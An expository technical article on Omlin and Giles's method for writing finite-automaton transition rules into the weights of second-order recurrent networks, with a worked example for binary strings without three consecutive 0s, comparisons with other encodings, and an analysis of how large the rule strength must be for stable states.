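# Inserting and Refining Symbolic Rules in Second-Order Recurrent Networks

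## Finite automata, second-order networks and the cycle of insertion, training and extraction

Rule insertion gives a neural network part of the answer before training begins. A network's weights normally start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In many problems, though, people already know something about the right answer and can state it as explicit rules. In the early 1990s Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles, working at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, developed a method for writing such rules into a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries its internal state from each step to the next. After training, they extracted rules from the network and compared them with the ones they had inserted.

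The rules were all transitions of finite automata. This narrow choice makes the results easy to check, because an automaton either accepts or rejects every string, and exact procedures can determine whether two automata accept the same strings.

### Finite automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite-state automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols from left to right. It begins in a fixed start state, and each symbol moves it to a next state determined only by the current state and that symbol. At the end of the string, it accepts or rejects the string according to the state it has reached. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses the standard formal definition of a DFA as a 5-tuple M = ⟨Σ, Q, R, F, δ⟩, where Σ = {a_1, …, a_m} is the alphabet, Q = {q_1, …, q_n} is the set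 of states, R is the start state, F is the set of accepting states and δ is the transition function. δ(q_j, a_k) = q_i means that symbol a_k moves the machine from state q_j to state q_i. A rule is one such transition, together with the accept or reject label of q_i if it is known.

A DFA's language is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if it is the language of some DFA. Regular languages are the smallest class in the Chomsky hierarchy, the usual ranking of formal languages by complexity. A DFA has a fixed number of states, and its only memory is its current state. It cannot check whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, because the count it would need can exceed the number of states. It can easily detect a forbidden pattern of fixed length.

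The binary strings without three consecutive 0s are a convenient example. Four states are enough:

| State | What it records | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 (start) | no trailing 0 | q2 | q1 | accept |
| q2 | one trailing 0 | q3 | q1 | accept |
| q3 | two trailing 0s | q4 | q1 | accept |
| q4 | 000 has occurred | q4 | q4 | reject |

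On the string 100100, the automaton goes through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2 and q3, and accepts. One more 0 takes it to q4, where it stays whatever comes next. The table holds eight rules, one for each pair of state and symbol. Someone with partial knowledge might have only a few of them, or just the rule that a third 0 in a row takes the automaton from q3 to q4 and makes it reject the string.

Researchers on grammar learning call this language Tomita-4, and it was among the first that Giles's group used. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues describe it as rejecting strings with more than three 0s in a row. That must be a mistake, because they give the automaton four states, and such a language needs a fifth to record a third trailing 0.

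### Second-order recurrent networks

The network that Omlin and Giles use has a set of state neurons S_i and one input neuron I_k for each symbol a_k. At each step it computes its new state from the old state and the current symbol:

S_i(t+1) = σ(b_i + Σ_jk W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bias b_i is a constant that sets how much input neuron i needs before its output rises. Each weight W_ijk has three indices: i for the neuron that receives the signal, j for the state neuron that sends it and k for the input symbol. The network is "second-order" because each weight multiplies the product of two signals, one from a state neuron and one from an input neuron. A first-order network weights the two signals separately and adds the results.

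The inserted code uses one state neuron for each DFA state, plus a response neuron, S_0, that indicates acceptance. The network accepts a string if the output of S_0 is above 0.5 when the string ends. A DFA with n states and m symbols thus becomes a network with n + 1 state neurons and m input neurons. The automaton above needs five state neurons and two input neurons, which give 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 second-order weights and five biases if every possible connection exists.

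The network receives each symbol in one-hot coding, in which the input neuron for the current symbol has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. Every product in the equation that includes an input neuron with the value 0 is zero, so only the weights for the current symbol have any effect at that step.

If the state neurons are also close to one-hot, the neuron for the current DFA state is near 1 and those for the other states are near 0. The product S_j I_k is then near 1 only when the automaton is in q_j and the symbol is a_k, so it detects the pair of state and symbol that the left-hand side of a rule specifies. For example, after the automaton has read 00, S_3 is near 1. If the next symbol is another 0, S_3 is the only neuron standing for a DFA state that forms a large product with the input neuron for 0. The input to S_4 is then roughly b_4 + W_430, plus small contributions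 from the other connections. If W_430 is large enough to overcome the bias, S_4 turns on, and the network has made the transition from q3 to q4. The same weight has no effect when the symbol is 1 and almost none when the automaton is in q1 or q2.

In Omlin and Giles's method, each rule therefore sets at most three weights. One turns the new state's neuron on, one turns the old state's neuron off and one sets the verdict. The eight rules in the example use at most 24 of the 50 weights. Omlin and Giles consider this an advantage for learning, because the remaining weights start without any bias towards the given rules. This advantage matters most when the rules are incomplete or wrong.

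A first-order network lacks this direct correspondence. One example is a two-state DFA that tracks whether a string has an even or an odd number of 1s. The neuron for "even" must turn on after the pairs (even, 0) and (odd, 1) and stay off after (even, 1) and (odd, 0). In a first-order network, its input is the sum of a state term, a symbol term and a bias. The inputs for the two "on" cases add up to the same total as those for the two "off" cases, because both totals contain the same terms. The first two inputs therefore cannot both lie above the neuron's threshold while the other two lie below it. First-order networks can still implement every DFA, but they need extra neurons. In a construction by Frasconi, Gori and Soda, as Omlin and Giles summarise it, the upper limit is 2mn − m + 3n neurons for n states and m symbols, or 26 for a four-state automaton over two symbols.

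Early evidence on whether second-order networks also learn better is limited. Giles and colleagues report that first-order networks were less likely to converge and took longer, but they call those results preliminary and did not publish their direct comparison of the two types.

The network learns by gradient descent. After it processes a training string, the error is E = ½(target − S_0)², where S_0 is the final output of the response neuron and the target is 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. The procedure then calculates the slope of the error with respect to each weight, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight grew. It moves every weight a small step against its slope and goes on to the next string.

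The training labels apply only to whole strings, so there is no label for the state the network should be in partway through a string. Gradient descent also adjusts weights that hold an inserted rule in the same way as weights that started at random, changing either if that lowers the error.

### How the method developed

Rule insertion grew out of experiments on grammatical inference that used no prior rules. Grammatical inference means finding a grammar from example strings labeled "in the language" or "not in the language". The general problem is computationally hard (NP-complete) even for regular grammars. Giles and colleagues nevertheless found that small second-order networks could often solve it from random starting weights. In their main test, a computer program generated a random ten-state automaton, which the researchers did not inspect beforehand. They trained networks on the first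 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, in two runs with six state neurons and two with ten. Three of the four runs converged in under 1,000 passes through the data.

The trained networks usually misclassified less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The automaton that the group extracted from them was identical to the hidden one, so it classifies strings of any length correctly. These results come from one small automaton and a handful of runs, but others had similar results. At the same conference, Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also trained such networks on simple binary languages and demonstrated their own extraction method. Giles's group followed with a journal article, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992).

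The idea of rule insertion already appears in the conference paper, where Giles and colleagues remark that a programmer can set the weights of a second-order network directly, fully or partially programming it to be a particular DFA. Partial programming was the interesting case because it raised the question of what a network gains from having some of the transitions in advance if it can find the whole automaton unaided.

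The first reported benefit of inserting rules was faster training. In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, Omlin and Giles (1992) reported that even weak hints seemed to shorten training by an order of magnitude. In *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, Giles and Omlin (1992) varied the amount of inserted knowledge and reported gains of "orders of magnitude", even with only a small fraction of the transitions in place, and no apparent loss in how well the networks classified new strings. By 1996 Omlin and Giles were describing the improvement as "proportional" to the amount of prior knowledge, using quotation marks around the word themselves. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with very large gains from a small fraction of the rules, and the grammars in the workshop experiments were simple. The papers consistently report faster training, but the size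 of the gain is harder to determine.

The next papers dealt with rules that might be wrong. After a 1993 conference paper on rule refinement, Giles and Omlin (1993) combined the separate techniques in *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules*. They reported that training could preserve the correct rules in a network and correct those that were inconsistent with the training data. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, tested this on a randomly generated grammar, counting a rule as incorrect if it was not in that grammar. An earlier version of the *Constructing* paper lists this article as accepted in 1993, under the title "Rule checking with recurrent neural networks", so the experiments on correcting rules came before most of the theory.

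That theory concerned a weakness that the experiments had exposed. Trained networks tend to get worse on long strings because the outputs of sigmoid neurons are never exactly 0 or 1, and small deviations can build up from step to step until the states become indistinguishable. Omlin's doctoral thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Symbolic information in recurrent neural networks* (1994), dates from this period. So does *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a technical report in which Omlin and Giles proved that sufficiently large weights keep the states distinct for strings of any length. They illustrated the proof with random DFAs of 10, 100 and 1,000 states. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in November 1996, gives the full argument and extends it to networks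 whose other weights are random. Omlin and Giles proved that a programmer can construct such a network, but did not claim that training can find one.

Other groups were doing related work with networks that have no feedback. Towell and Shavlik (1993), for example, used them to refine symbolic rules in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), including Giles, summarize the earlier research as showing that extracting rules from second-order networks is both possible and relatively stable.

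### Three steps and an ambiguity

The procedure has three steps. Insertion encodes the known transitions as large weights and initializes all other weights to small random values. Gradient descent then trains the whole network on labelled strings. Finally, an extraction algorithm groups the network's internal states into a finite number of clusters and follows the moves between them symbol by symbol to produce a DFA. Omlin and Giles compare the extracted transitions with the inserted ones to judge whether training has revised a rule.

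A match between the inserted and extracted rules does not prove that the inserted weights survived training. Suppose someone inserts the rule "in q3, on 0, go to q4", trains the network on strings such as 00 (accept), 000 (reject) and 1000 (reject), and then finds the same rule in the extracted automaton. The inserted weights may have come through training largely intact. But training may also have weakened or overwritten them, and the network may then have relearned the transition from the examples, possibly with different neurons. Relearning is a real possibility because Giles and colleagues had already shown that networks can learn this very language from random weights.

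The difficulty is greater for a perfectly trained network, because every regular language has exactly one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states. Any automaton that accepts just the strings without 000 must therefore reduce to the four-state one in the table, which includes the transition from q3 to q4 whether or not anyone inserted it. Comparing the rules before and after training therefore cannot show whether a correct inserted rule survived training or was learned again from the data. Distinguishing the two requires a record of how the weights changed during training, or a rule about which the training strings give no evidence.

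## Writing known transitions into the weights

To follow what training does to a rule, an experimenter must know which weights held the rule at the start. These weights are easy to find in Omlin and Giles's encoding, because it represents each transition with two or three weights that are used for only that transition. The weights are indexed by the current state and input symbol, and a DFA has only one transition for each such pair.

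### The encoding algorithm

Take a rule δ(q_j, a_k) = q_i. Omlin and Giles choose a positive number H, the rule strength, and go through steps 1 to 3 for every transition they know:

1. Set W_ijk to +H. When S_j is high and the symbol is a_k, this weight drives S_i high.
2. Set W_jjk to −H, which drives S_j low as the automaton leaves q_j. Skip this step if the transition is a self-loop, meaning that q_i is q_j itself. W_jjk is then the weight that step 1 has just set to +H.
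3. Set W_0jk to +H if q_i is an accepting state and to −H if it is a rejecting one. This weight drives the response neuron S_0 to the right verdict.
4. Set the bias of every state neuron, including S_0, to −H/2.
5. Begin each string with the start state's neuron at 1 and the neurons of all other states at 0. Set S_0 to 1 if the start state accepts and to 0 if it rejects, so that the network also classifies the empty string correctly.

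The bias works as a threshold. Let x be the sum of the signals that reach a neuron through +H weights, minus the sum of those through −H weights. The neuron's total input is H(x − ½), so its output is above 0.5 exactly when x is above ½. The neuron for the new state receives one high signal through a +H weight, so its x is about 1 and its input about +H/2. The neuron for the state that the automaton has just left has an x of about −1 and an input of about −3H/2. Neurons that the transition does not involve have an x near 0 and an input of about −H/2, so they stay low without a weight of their own. A larger H brings all outputs closer to 0 and 1, and how large H must be for long strings depends on the automaton.

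The verdict weight starts at S_j, the neuron for the old state, although the verdict concerns the new state. It can't start at S_i, the new state's neuron, because S_0 and S_i change at the same moment, and S_i is still low when the network computes S_0. A diagram in the same paper labels this weight W_0ik, as if it started at S_i, but the equations correctly use W_0jk. With W_0ik, the verdict would come one symbol late, and a network meant to accept only strings without 000 would accept the string 000.

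The algorithm seems to have stayed the same throughout the series of papers. In 1992, Giles and Omlin called insertion "a straightforward mapping of rules into weights and neurons". Omlin and Giles gave identical weights, biases and start values in their 1994 report on large automata. In 1996, they wrote that they had used the algorithm in both their 1992 experiments on training speed and their 1993 work on correcting rules. They do not say whether those early experiments also used −H/2 for every bias.

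### The example automaton in full

The automaton for strings without 000 has eight transitions, which determine the weights below. The last digit of each index is the symbol, so W_210 is the weight from S_1 to S_2 when the symbol is 0.

| Rule | Turns the new state on | Turns the old state off | Sets the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1, on 0, to q2 | W_210 = +H | W_110 = −H | W_010 = +H |
| q1, on 1, to q1 | W_111 = +H | self-loop | W_011 = +H |
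| q2, on 0, to q3 | W_320 = +H | W_220 = −H | W_020 = +H |
| q2, on 1, to q1 | W_121 = +H | W_221 = −H | W_021 = +H |
| q3, on 0, to q4 | W_430 = +H | W_330 = −H | W_030 = −H |
| q3, on 1, to q1 | W_131 = +H | W_331 = −H | W_031 = +H |
| q4, on 0, to q4 | W_440 = +H | self-loop | W_040 = −H |
| q4, on 1, to q4 | W_441 = +H | self-loop | W_041 = −H |

According to Omlin and Giles, an automaton with n states and m symbols needs at most 3mn weights, which is 24 for this automaton. Each of its three self-loops needs one fewer weight, so the actual number is 21. All five biases are −H/2.

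Of the network's 50 second-order weights, 29 remain free. Ten of these lead out of S_0, because no transition depends on the previous verdict. The other 19 connect a state and a symbol to a neuron that is not involved in that transition. For example, a nonzero W_230 would push S_2 up or down when the automaton reads a 0 in q3, although the correct next state is q4. If the network only needs to run the automaton, the free weights are set to zero. If it will be trained, they start at small random values in [−W, W].

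The string 0001 shows the encoding at work. With H = 8 and all free weights at zero, the outputs of the neurons are:

| String so far | S_0 (verdict) | S_1 | S_2 | S_3 | S_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 00 | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| 000 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.982 |
| 0001 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.979 |

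On the first 0, W_210 raises the input of S_2 from −4 to +4, and W_110 lowers the input of S_1 to −12. The second 0 moves the high signal to S_3 in the same way. On the third 0, W_430 turns on S_4, while W_030 lowers S_0 from 0.973 to almost zero. On the final 1, W_441 keeps S_4 high and W_041 keeps S_0 low, so the network correctly rejects the string.

The outputs only approximate 0 and 1. After 00, S_3 is at 0.976, slightly below the 0.982 that S_2 reached one step earlier. Part of the loss occurs because S_2 passed on 0.982 instead of 1. The rest comes from step 2 of the algorithm. S_3's leftover output of 0.018 from the previous step feeds back through W_330 = −H and partly cancels the signal that turns S_3 on.

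Step 2 is optional when the whole automaton is known, because the bias alone turns off any neuron that receives no high signal. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) uses a scheme very close to Omlin and Giles's in which the weights are only +H or 0. With this scheme, the example automaton needs 13 nonzero weights, eight for the transitions and five more for the transitions that end in an accepting state. After 00, S_3 would reach 0.979, but S_2, the neuron for the state just left, would be at 0.021. With the −H weight, S_2 falls below 0.0001. At H = 8 the choice makes little practical difference.

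Carrasco and colleagues also describe a version that needs no biases. It sets every weight to +H or −H, so each transition pushes down all the neurons that should be off. This works for a complete automaton, but it leaves no free weights.

### Inserting only some of the rules

The algorithm sets the weights for known transitions and leaves the others free. If a transition is known but its accept or reject label is not, the algorithm sets only the transition weights, and W_0jk stays free. For example, if the only known rule is that a third 0 takes the automaton from q3 to q4 and makes it reject, the algorithm sets W_430, W_330 and W_030 and leaves the other 47 weights free.

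This rule has no effect at first, because it acts only when S_3 is high and no inserted weight turns S_3 on. Training has to build the path from the start state to S_3, and nothing makes it use S_3 for "two trailing 0s". It could represent that state with another neuron, or with several, and learn to reject 000 there, leaving the inserted rule unused. Inserting the rules that lead from q1 to q2 and from q2 to q3 as well would prevent this, because they connect the third rule to the start vector. Giles and Omlin's experiments varied the amount of inserted knowledge, but its position in the automaton should matter as well.

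Before training, a missing transition also makes the network reject the string. Suppose someone inserts only the two rules for q1. After the first 0 of the string 00, S_2 is high. No rule applies to the second 0, so S_0 receives only its bias of −H/2 and a small random contribution, and its output drops to about 0.02 if H is 8. S_1 and S_2 also go low, and with no known state active, the inserted rules cannot turn one on again. The network therefore rejects 00 and every longer string that begins with it, including 001, which belongs to the language. If the language contains most short strings, the network starts with a large error toward rejection, even though the inserted rules are correct.

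Omlin and Giles set all biases to −H/2 when they encode a complete DFA. Their diagram for a single rule shows this value only for neurons S_i, S_j and S_0, and does not specify a bias for neurons that appear in no rule. With a bias near zero, such a neuron would output about 0.5, which would make the state code less clean but help gradient descent, because the sigmoid is steepest there.

The encoding also requires choosing the number of neurons. A complete DFA with n states needs n + 1. If the number of states is unknown, the network needs at least S_0 and one neuron for each state that appears in a rule, plus some spare neurons for states that training may have to add. Omlin and Giles allow for networks much larger than a given DFA requires, but their proofs assume the smallest possible network, and they give no formula for how many spare neurons to add.

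An exact count is probably unnecessary. In the earlier experiments, networks with six state neurons learned a ten-state automaton, so training can represent a state as a pattern over several neurons. The number of weights grows quickly, however. A fully connected network with N state neurons has mN² second-order weights, so doubling the neurons quadruples the weights. With ten state neurons in addition to S_0, the example would have 242 weights. The complete set of rules would fix the same 21, and the other 221 would start as random noise on the encoded automaton. Slightly too many neurons still seems safer than too few, because with too few, any new state has to share neurons that the rules already use.

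Leaving most weights free to adapt helps more as the automaton grows, because the rules take up a smaller share of the weights. For a DFA with n states and m symbols, at most 3mn of the m(n + 1)² weights hold rules, a share of roughly 3/n. Rules take up 42% of the weights in the four-state example, but at most 3% (600 of 20,402) for a DFA with 100 states and two symbols.

The free weights are also constrained by the bias of −H/2, which affects everything that reaches a neuron, whether or not a rule is involved. If the transition from q2 to q3 is missing, a single weight can supply it only by growing from near zero to more than H/2, which is 4 when H is 8. Gradient descent takes only small steps toward that value, because the neuron's output is close to 0, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Carrasco and colleagues consider this saturation a serious problem for inserting partial knowledge before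 training. They therefore look for the smallest weights that still give a reliable encoding, and concede that even those are rather large for gradient descent.

### First-order and second-order encodings

In a first-order network, the weight from S_3 to S_4 applies regardless of the input symbol. Raising it to encode "from q3 to q4 on 0" therefore also pushes S_4 up when the automaton is in q3 and reads a 1. For some automata, other weights can compensate for this.

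With binary strings and one neuron per state, compensation is impossible for a state q_i exactly when one state leads to q_i on 0 but not on 1, and another leads to q_i on 1 but not on 0. This "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern occurs in the automaton that checks whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s.

The automaton for strings without 000 happens to be one that a first-order network with the same five neurons can run. S_4, for example, needs a weight of 2H from itself, H from S_3 and H from the input neuron for 0, with a bias of −3H/2. Its total input is then at least +H/2 in the three cases where it should be on (q3 with 0, and q4 with either symbol) and at most −H/2 in all others. But a programmer has to find these values for all the transitions into q4 together, and may have to find new ones when a single transition changes. First-order weights are therefore poorly suited to inserting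 a few rules that might be wrong.

Goudreau, Giles and colleagues (1994), in *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that single-layer second-order networks are strictly more powerful than single-layer first-order ones when both use threshold neurons, whose output jumps straight from 0 to 1. A first-order network with extra output layers can implement any finite automaton, but only if the programmer splits states, replacing a state with equivalent copies.

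*On the Correspondence between Neural Folding Architectures and Tree Automata* (Kuchler, 1998) extends the result to tree automata, which read branching trees instead of strings. It shows that one first-order layer cannot compute all of their transition functions, even with sigmoid neurons, while one layer with higher-order connections can. The counterexample is again a parity automaton.

A common way to split states is to keep one copy of each state for every symbol that could have led there. For example, the copy "q1, reached by a 1" should turn on if the symbol is 1 and the previous state was q1, q2 or q3. A first-order neuron can do this with a weight of +H from every copy of those three states, a weight of +H from the input neuron for 1, and a bias of −3H/2. Only one state is active at a time, so the neuron's net input rises above zero only if both the symbol and the previous state match.

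Splitting largely restores the match between rules and weights, because each rule now determines its own connections from the copies of the old state to one copy of the new state. It also makes the network larger. Carrasco and colleagues state that this construction needs mn hidden neurons in an Elman network, a first-order recurrent network with a separate output layer. The example automaton would need eight hidden neurons and an output neuron.

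Kuchler points out that second-order connections save neurons but require more arithmetic per connection. For strings, each weight requires two multiplications instead of one. With one-hot inputs, a programmer can avoid most of these multiplications by using only the weights for the current symbol.

### What other encodings cost

In 1967, Marvin Minsky published a way to build automata out of neurons, and in 1991 Alon, Dewdney and Ott found one that needs fewer neurons. Horne and Hush reduced the number further in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*. Omlin and Giles compare these methods, and two by Frasconi's group, with their own. In the table, n is the number of states and m is the number of symbols, and O(n) means that a quantity grows at most in proportion to n.

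| Encoding | Type of neuron | Neurons | Weights | Limit on connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | threshold, first-order | O(mn) | O(mn) | none |
| Alon and colleagues, any weights | threshold, first-order | O(n^(3/4)) | not given | none |
| Alon and colleagues, restricted weights | threshold, first-order | O(n) | not given | limited fan-out |
| Horne and Hush, any weights | threshold, first-order | O(√(mn log n / (log m + log n))) | not given | none |
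| Horne and Hush, weights ±1 | threshold, first-order | O(√(mn log n)) | O(mn log n) | none |
| Horne and Hush, two inputs per neuron | threshold, first-order | O(mn log n / (log m + log n)) | O(n) | fan-in of 2 |
| Frasconi's group, 1993 | sigmoid, first-order | O(mn) | O(n²) | none |
| Frasconi's group, 1996 | sigmoid and radial, first-order | O(n) | O(n²) | none |
| Omlin and Giles | sigmoid, second-order | O(n) | O(mn) | fan-out of 3m |

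Fan-in is the number of connections into a neuron, and fan-out is the number leading out of it. In Omlin and Giles's encoding, a state neuron sends out at most three programmed weights per symbol, however many states there are. In the example, which has two symbols, S_2 and S_3 reach the maximum of six. The limit on fan-out would help anyone building the network as a chip, a use that Omlin and Giles have in mind. Fan-in grows with the number of states, because S_0 receives a weight from every pair of state and symbol. That is eight weights in the example and 200 for a DFA with 100 states over two symbols.

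The closest alternatives for rule insertion are the sigmoid networks of Frasconi's group, because gradient descent needs smooth neurons. Their 1993 construction gives each state a neuron but requires successive state codes to differ in only one neuron, so the programmer first has to add temporary states to the automaton. In the example that Omlin and Giles reproduce, three states become six. Three further layers of neurons then compute logical ANDs and ORs to carry out the transitions, which usually take several time steps. The group wanted this variable timing for speech recognition, where it intended its networks to combine fixed rules with learning.

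This construction needs at most m(n² + m + 5n − 5) + 6n weights. For four states and two symbols, that limit is 90 weights, while Omlin and Giles need 21. For 100 states and the same two symbols, the limit is 21,594 weights and 698 neurons, while Omlin and Giles need at most 600 weights and 101 neurons. The O(n²) in the table leaves out part of the difference because it treats alphabet size as fixed.

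The threshold networks can be much smaller. For a binary alphabet, Horne and Hush's smallest construction needs only on the order of √n neurons. It stores the current state as a binary number and computes the next one with a multilayer network. Seven neurons can distinguish 100 states, but computing the transitions takes more. Alon and colleagues proved that a fully connected threshold network needs at least on the order of (n log n)^(1/3) neurons. Omlin and Giles also note that their own algorithm cannot encode arbitrary DFAs in only log n neurons.

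Omlin and Giles's network is larger mainly because it gives each state its own neuron, not because its weights are simple. Horne and Hush found that restricting all weights to +1 and −1 increases the number of neurons in their construction only by a factor of √(log n), which is eight for an automaton with 18 × 10^18 states.

Compact encodings are also possible with sigmoid neurons. Carrasco and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Šíma that converts any threshold network into a sigmoid one with the same behavior, although its weights are about twice as large as those in their own method. However, a binary state code is poorly suited to inserting rules, because every neuron takes part in the codes of about half the states and the layers that compute the next code serve many transitions at once. To add or correct one rule, a programmer would generally have to redesign part of the circuit that other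 rules depend on. An experimenter could also no longer check how training had changed a rule by inspecting three weights.

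## Choosing how strongly to write the rules

The encoding leaves one number to choose, the rule strength H. At H = 8, the example network kept its high signals near 0.98 and its low signals near 0.02 while it read the string 0001. A single low signal of 0.02 does no harm, but a neuron can receive several of them through +H weights at once. When the example automaton reads a 1, the states q1, q2 and q3 all lead to q1, so S_1 receives the outputs of three neurons through +H weights. If the automaton is in q4, all three outputs should be low and S_1 should stay low, but if the outputs add up to more than ½, S_1 turns on. Even a smaller sum raises S_1 a little, and its higher output then adds to the sum at the next step.

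Whether the network stays correct on long strings depends on whether this drift stops.

### A neuron that feeds itself

The simplest case is S_4 after the automaton has reached q4. Its only strong input is its own output, which returns with a weight of +H, and its bias is −H/2. If its current output is x, its next output is

h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2))

Reading 1,000 more symbols means applying h 1,000 times. The result depends on the fixed points of h, the values of x for which h(x) = x.

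One fixed point is always x = ½, where the curve of h is steepest, with a slope of H/4. When H is at most 4, the curve is never steeper than the line y = x, so the two cross only once and applying h repeatedly moves every starting value towards ½. With H = 3, a neuron that starts at 1 outputs 0.82, 0.72, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.59 over the next five steps, and one that starts at 0 outputs 0.18, 0.28, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.41. After a dozen symbols, both are within about 0.01 of ½, and the network no longer distinguishes "in q4" from "not in q4".

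Above H = 4, the curve is steeper than the line at ½, so it crosses the line again on either side, giving three fixed points. The middle one is now unstable, so values near it move away. The outer two are stable, and by symmetry they add up to 1. They lie at about 0.37 and 0.63 when H = 4.1, and at 0.021 and 0.979 when H = 8. At H = 8, any output above ½ moves towards 0.979 and any output below ½ moves towards 0.021, however many symbols follow, so each step reduces small errors instead of passing them on.

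### Adding several low signals

Most neurons also receive other neurons' low signals. Let D be the largest number of states that lead to the same next state on the same symbol. In the worst case, a neuron that should stay low receives D low signals through +H weights, all with the same value x. Its next output is then

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(H(1 − 2Dx)/2))

The low signals start at 0 and rise from step to step. If f has a low fixed point, they stop there. If it has none, they keep climbing until they are high.

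A larger D makes the curve D times steeper and moves its steep part from x = ½ to x = 1/(2D), so a much smaller low signal is enough to set off the climb. Raising H pushes the left end of the curve down until it touches the line y = x, and at that value of H a low fixed point first appears. Where the two touch, f(x) = x and the slope of f is 1, which means that HDx(1 − x) = 1. Solving these two equations gives

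H = 2/(1 − x) + 2 ln((1 − x)/x) and D = 1/(Hx(1 − x))

Each x between 0 and ½ gives one value of D and a corresponding threshold for H. Omlin and Giles state the same condition in a slightly different form. Carrasco and colleagues calculated the values below, except those in the last row, which follow from the same equations.

| D | H must exceed | Low signal at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
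| 2 | 7.18 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 10.58 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 11.47 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 16.86 | 0.0006 |

The example automaton has D = 3, because three states lead to q1 on a 1. H = 8.4 is therefore enough to keep its low signals low on every possible string. H = 8 is slightly too small for this guarantee, although the network may still work. The size of the alphabet doesn't matter, because the network uses only the current symbol's weights at each step.

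High signals are less of a problem. In the worst case, the new state neuron's own leftover low signal weakens them slightly through its −H weight. Low signals that arrive through +H weights strengthen them. With D = 3 and H = 8.4, the high signals never fall below about 0.97.

### The example automaton in q4

The drift is easy to follow in the example automaton if it reads 000 and then nothing but 1s. It should stay in q4 for good. With all free weights at zero, the neurons that matter for S_1 change as follows at each 1:

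- S_1 becomes σ(H(S_1 + S_2 + S_3 − ½)).
- S_2 becomes σ(H(−S_2 − ½)), and S_3 changes in the same way.

At H = 6, S_2 and S_3 soon settle at 0.038 each. Together they add 0.076 to the sum that reaches S_1, which is just enough to remove its low fixed point. Iterating the equations gives these outputs for S_1:

| Number of 1s after 000 | S_1 at H = 6 | S_1 at H = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
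| 5 | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.062 |
| 15 | 0.242 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.310 | 0.062 |
| 25 | 0.609 | 0.062 |
| 30 | 0.961 | 0.062 |

These figures are an illustration, not a published experiment. At H = 6, S_1 rises slowly at first, by 0.007 per step near 0.21, because the curve almost touches the line there. It then speeds up and is on after about 25 steps. At H = 7, it settles at 0.062. The low fixed point for this input appears at about H = 6.1. This is well below the guaranteed value of 8.36, mainly because the −H weights on S_2 and S_3 hold two of the three low signals down.

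The network still gives the correct answer at H = 6. S_4 remains at 0.93, so the network now has two high state neurons, one for q4 and one for q1. Their effects on the response neuron roughly cancel, and its bias of −H/2 leads the network to reject. S_0 never rises above 0.09.

The network reaches the correct verdict here by luck. If the accept and reject labels are swapped, so that the automaton accepts exactly the strings that contain 000, the state neurons behave as before and the bias still pushes the output toward rejection. The network now wrongly rejects the string from the 23rd 1 onwards. Correct verdicts on test strings are therefore weak evidence that a network's internal states are intact.

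### What Omlin and Giles proved

Omlin and Giles's 1996 theorem generalizes this argument to any DFA. The encoding keeps high and low signals apart on strings of any length if H meets three conditions. H must be large enough for both kinds of signal to have stable fixed points. The low fixed point must be low enough that the low signals together cannot turn a neuron on. The high fixed point must be high enough to turn the next neuron on even after the loss from the −H weight. If a further condition for the response neuron also holds, the network accepts exactly the same strings as the DFA.

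The inequalities in Omlin and Giles's 1994 report contain a small error. A neuron's output is below 0.5 when its total input is below 0, but they only require the total input to be below 0.5. Their size limit is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + 1/H, or about 10% at H = 10. The 1996 version makes a similar comparison, with the unstable fixed point in place of 0.5. The conclusion still holds, because an H above the threshold in the table already stops the low signals at their fixed point.

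A more important limit is that the theorem is "only a proof of existence", as Omlin and Giles put it. It does not imply that gradient descent would find such a network or keep one it was given. The proof also assumes a complete DFA, because the high signal can die out at a missing transition whatever the value of H.

There is some evidence that training can produce stable states when noise is added to the recurrent neurons. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), the activations of networks trained this way formed separate clusters, and the networks jumped between them as a DFA moves between states. Noise probably helps because it causes more errors in networks whose states drift easily. But this is a special training procedure, so the result doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent would also produce stable states.

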